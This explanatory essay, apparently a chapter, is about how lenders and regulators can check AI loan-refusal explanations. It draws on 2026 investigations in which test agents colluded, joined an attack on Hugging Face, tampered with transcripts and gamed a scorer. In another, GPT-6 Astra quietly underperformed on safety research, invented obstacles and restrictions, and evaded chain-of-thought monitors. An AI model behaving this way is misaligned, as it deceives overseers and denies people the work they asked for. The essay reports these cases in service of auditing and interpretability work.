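A lender can check a model's explanation in ways it could hardly check a loan officer's. It can compare the reasons in a refusal letter with records of what the system did, run the system again on altered versions of the applicant's file, and, if the lender or the developer has the weights, measure the activations behind the refusal. Researchers used all three kinds of check in 2026, mostly on subjects unrelated to lending.

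### Reading the records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

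The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. Our lender has far less because its provider gives it only summaries and an encrypted copy.

The investigators concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their exercises. Many agents had exercises that were impossible by mistake, and the group had found a way to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the board. But in their chains of thought, the agents expected the scorer to disqualify anyone who had got an answer improperly, so they would have seen little use in stolen answers. OpenAI hadn't included that check, but the agents' mistaken belief still helps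 to explain the attack.

The agents' conduct here supports what they wrote, but the evidence about why individual agents joined the attack is weaker. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly took part. According to Redwood Research, these agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected the shared research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. A log of an agent's actions would look much the same whether it joined to help the others or itself. Some agents ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own exercises, which fits a wish to help. But other agents had pressed some of them to do so, choosing ones with little left to lose.

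The chains of thought are more believable where they contain admissions. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset clearly expressed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, which an agent trying to look innocent would be unlikely to write down. Whenever an agent gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automatic scorer, and no agent mentioned wanting to fool people. This second finding is weaker because agents could have had that aim without mentioning it. However, the agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, and one wondered whether anybody was logging them.

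Some of the tampering worked. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained entries that misreported what the agent had done. If that share holds for the whole set, roughly 90 transcripts contain such entries. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but they could count only what they detected. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a simpler case from another test, in which an agent that had to cite a web page for a list of lakes put its own answer online and cited that. A log isn't worth much as a check on an agent unless another program writes it and the agent can't change it.

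The transcripts were also too long for the three investigators to read. They handed much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents", and ran their experiments with about $400,000 of free credits for using AI models. OpenAI presumably supplied the credits, so its own models probably did much of the reading, which is awkward in an investigation of OpenAI's models. The program that sorted the messages was especially bad at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators had to merge the two categories. They made mistakes themselves, such as taking an agent's name, which kept appearing in the messages, for a stage of a project until their third visit.

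OpenAI decided what data the investigators could see. It gave them more after they pointed out gaps, but they never received a small fraction of the relevant activity. Earlier incidents during training were outside the agreed scope. The investigators could report that the agents were inclined to help one another, but these limits made it hard to find out how training had produced that inclination. A developer would need to know this to prevent a repeat.

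Future investigators may have less written reasoning to examine. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning settings, some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. Such records, like the loan agent's log, can establish what an agent did, but investigators would have to guess its motive.

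### Running the task again

A paired test can detect an influence that doesn't appear in the records. OpenAI relied on one in a report of 4 November 2026 about a fault in GPT-6 Astra. The company's researchers had noticed in August that Astra worked badly on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One project, which evaluated whether models commit sabotage, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

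An invented obstacle is a false stated reason for leaving work undone, and the two usual safeguards, reading the chain of thought and running monitors, didn't catch it. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that in most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and that its monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Two months earlier, OpenAI had cited a drop in such flags as a sign of progress. Astra drew about half as many serious ones as its predecessor across 54,000 simulated coding tasks, but that count leaves out any misalignment the monitors missed.

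To measure the fault, OpenAI prepared two versions of each programming task. The code did the same thing in both, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. One version presented the work as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI scored each run against a hidden list of items that a complete solution should contain. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

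Astra sometimes refused openly, and sometimes wrote in its chain that it would hold back without telling the user. OpenAI removed these runs in turn to see how much of the gap they explained:

| Runs left in the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

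Stated decisions to withhold help account for only 0.3 points, so searching the chains for them and removing every run that contained one would have missed most of the problem.

The fall from 4.7 to 0.75 looks like proof that ethical doubt caused the rest. It isn't, because the framing also affects which runs express doubt. Removing them can therefore leave two groups of runs that are no longer alike. Imagine that half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that the safety framing cuts Astra's work by three-eighths on every task, whatever it writes in its chain:

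| | Capabilities framing | Safety framing |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 24% | 15% |
| Hard tasks | 8% | 5% |
| Average | 16% | 10% |

Suppose only the hard tasks have safety versions that mention something like evading a monitor, so Astra expresses doubt in every safety run of a hard task and in no other run. Removing the runs with doubt leaves only easy tasks under the safety framing, which average 15%. The capabilities runs still include both easy and hard tasks and average 16%. The gap shrinks from six points to one, although doubt did not affect any run.

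OpenAI could guard against this by removing the matching capabilities run whenever it removes a safety run. In the example, that would leave the easy tasks on both sides and a gap of nine points. But training might also have given Astra an aversion to certain work that both reduces its effort and, as a side effect, puts a line of doubt in its chain. Removing the doubtful runs would then remove the gap, even with matching and even if the line itself had no effect. To test whether the line affects the work, researchers would have to add or delete it mid-chain and see whether the work that followed changed.

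The last exclusion must also have removed a large part of the test. If the capabilities score stayed near 16%, the safety score had to rise from about 11% to 15%. Even if every run with doubt scored zero, OpenAI would have had to remove at least a quarter of the remaining safety runs to produce that rise. In OpenAI employees' everyday use of Astra, doubt appeared in 7.9% of chains for safety tasks and 2.9% for capabilities tasks. Those tasks weren't matched, but the difference is consistent with the subject of the work affecting how often Astra expresses doubt.

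When the instructions told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half, to about nine points. This is more direct evidence about the cause, and it supports OpenAI's view that excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, suggests that the model treats the tasks as dubious but avoids refusing outright. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing group Apollo Research, similarly thinks safety research resembles the requests that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger a refusal.

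Training could have produced such behaviour by rewarding it. The gap was almost zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and widened to six points during it. OpenAI found that one of the graders in that training, at least on certain tests, scored quietly doing less higher than either refusing openly or solving the task completely. It also found that one set of training examples made models more likely to invent restrictions on what they were allowed to do. Subtracting that set's effect from Astra's weights removed the gap. But OpenAI couldn't establish that either the grader or the examples had caused the fault, and such a subtraction may also change other things in the model.

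The most alarming explanation is that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety research. OpenAI searched many chains and found no sign of this, or of Astra hiding its abilities in order to influence how OpenAI would use it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI still couldn't rule out motives Astra hadn't written down. This caution is justified, because most of the underperformance hadn't shown up in the chains either, and Astra has much more control over its chain than earlier models had.

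An OpenAI employee known as roon thinks the model is just uncomfortable with work such as training other models to break their safeguards. Keltan, who works for MIRI, an organisation that campaigns about the dangers of AI, found that Astra kept spoiling videos about those dangers but made usable ones for a youth arts charity. This doesn't quite fit roon's explanation, because making a video about AI's dangers involves nothing like an exploit. But Keltan dislikes OpenAI, and the two sets of videos weren't matched, so the result is little more than a reason to run another paired test. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, says a model with an objection ought to tell the user, which holds whatever the cause was.

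OpenAI's design would be useful to the lender because it measured how much work the model did, whereas the paired tests of the loan system have so far compared only decisions. Suppose the agent opens all twelve monthly statements in a Riverside file but stops after eight in the matching Hillside file, then refuses the Hillside applicant, saying it couldn't confirm a steady income. That reason would be accurate given the evidence the agent had, but the agent lacked evidence because it stopped early. Comparing how many statements it opened in each file would reveal this more directly than comparing approval rates.

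Repeated runs also have a weakness, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its safety report, as quoted by thezvi. A lender can reduce the risk by building its test pairs from real files and sending them through the ordinary queue. Even then, people can agree on the size of an effect but disagree completely about its cause, as the Astra report shows.

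### Turning activations into words

A model's chain of thought can omit a reason behind its decision, and repeated runs can't identify that reason, so researchers have tried to read it from the model's activations. Earlier methods could test a specific hypothesis about a computation, such as the step through Texas, but took hours of work for each prompt. Newer tools produce a plain-language description of any activation.

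Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are the most ambitious of these. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how they work. One copy of the model receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short phrases about it. A second copy reads those phrases and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original. This reward doesn't require readable English, so Anthropic starts by training the first copy on Claude's summaries of text, then penalises it for drifting from that style.

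The score for the whole system is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and rebuilding from the description gives 3, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's systems for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8. Each system reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

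The descriptions have helped researchers find the causes of a model's behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating them as Russian. Anthropic's researchers then searched the training data and found translated questions paired with untranslated answers. In another test, an auditing agent using this tool worked out the hidden goal of the Claude model that researchers had trained to exploit reward models, without the training data that auditors with earlier tools had needed.

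Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) object that a description can score well and still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, a description from the loan system might read "a Hillside address; the model is estimating the distance to the nearest branch". The first half may be enough for the second copy to rebuild the activation, but the applicant and the regulator care mostly about the second half. If that half said instead that the model was treating the district as a sign of default, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt numbers, whichever account was true.

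Anthropic's own results partly support this objection. Its researchers deleted individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld infer that the score rewards closeness, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be close. The pattern was noisy, and all the claims were about the text the model had read, not about what it was doing with the text. But the rate of invented details stayed flat throughout training, which one wouldn't expect if the score put much pressure on the writer to be accurate.

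Some of Anthropic's experiments did more than compute the score. When a description showed Claude planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence about what the activation does, but point out that it came from changing the model and watching its output. The score alone would have been just as high for any wording that produced the same rebuilt activation.

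This seems right, and it is largely consistent with Anthropic's technical paper, which recommends treating the descriptions as hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld's stronger objection is that no independent test exists for the cases where people most want the tool, such as a model with a hidden goal that nobody planted. The loan system is easier to check, because if a description mentions the applicant's address, the lender can change the address and run the file again. The tool could then help the lender decide which details to test.

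Anthropic published another method in July 2026, the Jacobian lens, as part of its work on representations that a model can put into words. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, explain the calculation. Researchers estimate how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer, at that word and every later one, and average this over a large body of ordinary text. The result is a matrix *J* for each layer. Multiplying an activation *h* by *J*, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary:

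word probabilities = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*))

*W* is the matrix the model normally uses to score words, norm is its usual rescaling, and softmax is the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If "Hillside" and "risk" get the highest probabilities at a middle layer, the activation there tends to push the model towards saying those words. This method comes closer to measuring effects than a rebuilding score does, because it starts from how changes at one layer affect later ones. But it averages those effects over general text and treats them as proportional to the changes, so it may describe a particular loan decision badly. It also concerns what the model is disposed to say, which need not be what decided the verdict.

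Wang and colleagues use the lens in a detector called VERITAS. They collect questions for which they have both a faithful and an unfaithful chain of thought, and average the difference in activations between the two at each layer and from the start of the chain to the end. The lens translates these differences into words. In faithful chains, words about the task stay prominent, and words about checking become more prominent towards the end. In unfaithful chains, words about the task fade early, and words for explaining and reporting are more prominent. A simple classifier then scores new chains by how closely their activations follow the faithful pattern.

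Across five sets of questions, VERITAS had an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 with a Qwen model and 0.737 with a Llama model. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the faithful chains and the unfaithful chains that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The best rival methods reached 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. A language model that judged the Qwen chains from their text alone averaged about 0.58, hardly better than guessing. This is more evidence that one can seldom tell from the text alone whether a chain is faithful.

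An accuracy of 75% is still too low to settle an individual case. Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 refusal letters are unfaithful, and a detector correctly classifies three-quarters of each kind. It flags 75 unfaithful letters and 225 faithful ones, so only a quarter of its flags are correct. The lender could reasonably use it to choose which refusals to retest first, but on this evidence it would be unfair to tell an applicant that her letter was false, and unwise to assure another that hers was true. The detector was also trained on labelled reasoning chains, mostly answers to exam-style questions, and nobody has reported how it performs on loan files.

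### What a forum would need from the lender

A regulator or court can use these checks only if the lender starts keeping evidence before anyone complains. At a minimum, it would need the following:

| What the lender keeps | What the forum can do with it |
|---|---|
| The file exactly as the model received it, with the instructions and letter template | Run the case again with one fact changed |
| The version of the model, its settings, and a way to keep using it | Make sure that the repeated runs test the system that refused her |
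| A log that the agent cannot alter | Check what it fetched, calculated or skipped |
| The raw chain of thought, or a right to obtain it from the provider | Look for admissions and for factors worth testing |
| The results of every test, including unfavourable ones | See whether the lender reported only the tests that suited it |

Keeping the model available may be the hardest of these for a small lender that rents it, because the provider can withdraw an old version at any time. The lender would need a contract that requires the provider to keep that version for as long as applicants can bring complaints.

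A paired audit reveals little about any one person, but with these materials a forum could test the applicant's own file. Suppose it runs her file 200 times with her Hillside postcode and 200 times with a Riverside one, and the system refuses her 180 times and 60 times respectively. At most 60 of the 180 Hillside refusals would have happened with the Riverside postcode too, so her postcode made the difference in at least 120 of them, or two in three. A court that decides on the balance of probabilities could uphold her complaint on that evidence without knowing why the system marks Hillside down.

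Evidence from activations would usually have to come from the developer. Šekrst and Geld suggest rules a forum could adopt for reporting such evidence. The report should separate what a description identifies, such as a Hillside address, from what it claims the model was doing with it, and mark that claim as a hypothesis until somebody has tested it by changing the model or its input. The report should also give the tool's error rate on claims that people can check, as a minimum estimate of how often it is wrong about the rest. Šekrst and Geld would ask for more testing where a mistake would do more harm, so a description might be enough to start an inquiry into the lender but not to decide the applicant's case.

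The applicant needs only the facts the system used about her, the results of rerunning her own file, and a statement of which reasons in her letter those runs support. The regulator needs the paired tests across many files and the means to repeat a sample of them, since a lender that chooses the files can pick ones that show no gap.

Trade secrets and other customers' data will limit what the lender can publish, and the Hugging Face investigation offers a partial model. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. They also stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A regulator's expert could make a similar statement to an applicant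 about evidence she isn't allowed to see.

But the investigators were in OpenAI's offices by invitation. They acknowledge that they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI itself argued, in a statement quoted by Engadget, that people outside the companies must be able to examine the evidence themselves. For the loan refusal, that would mean giving the regulator a legal right to the records and the model, so its access doesn't depend on the lender's goodwill.
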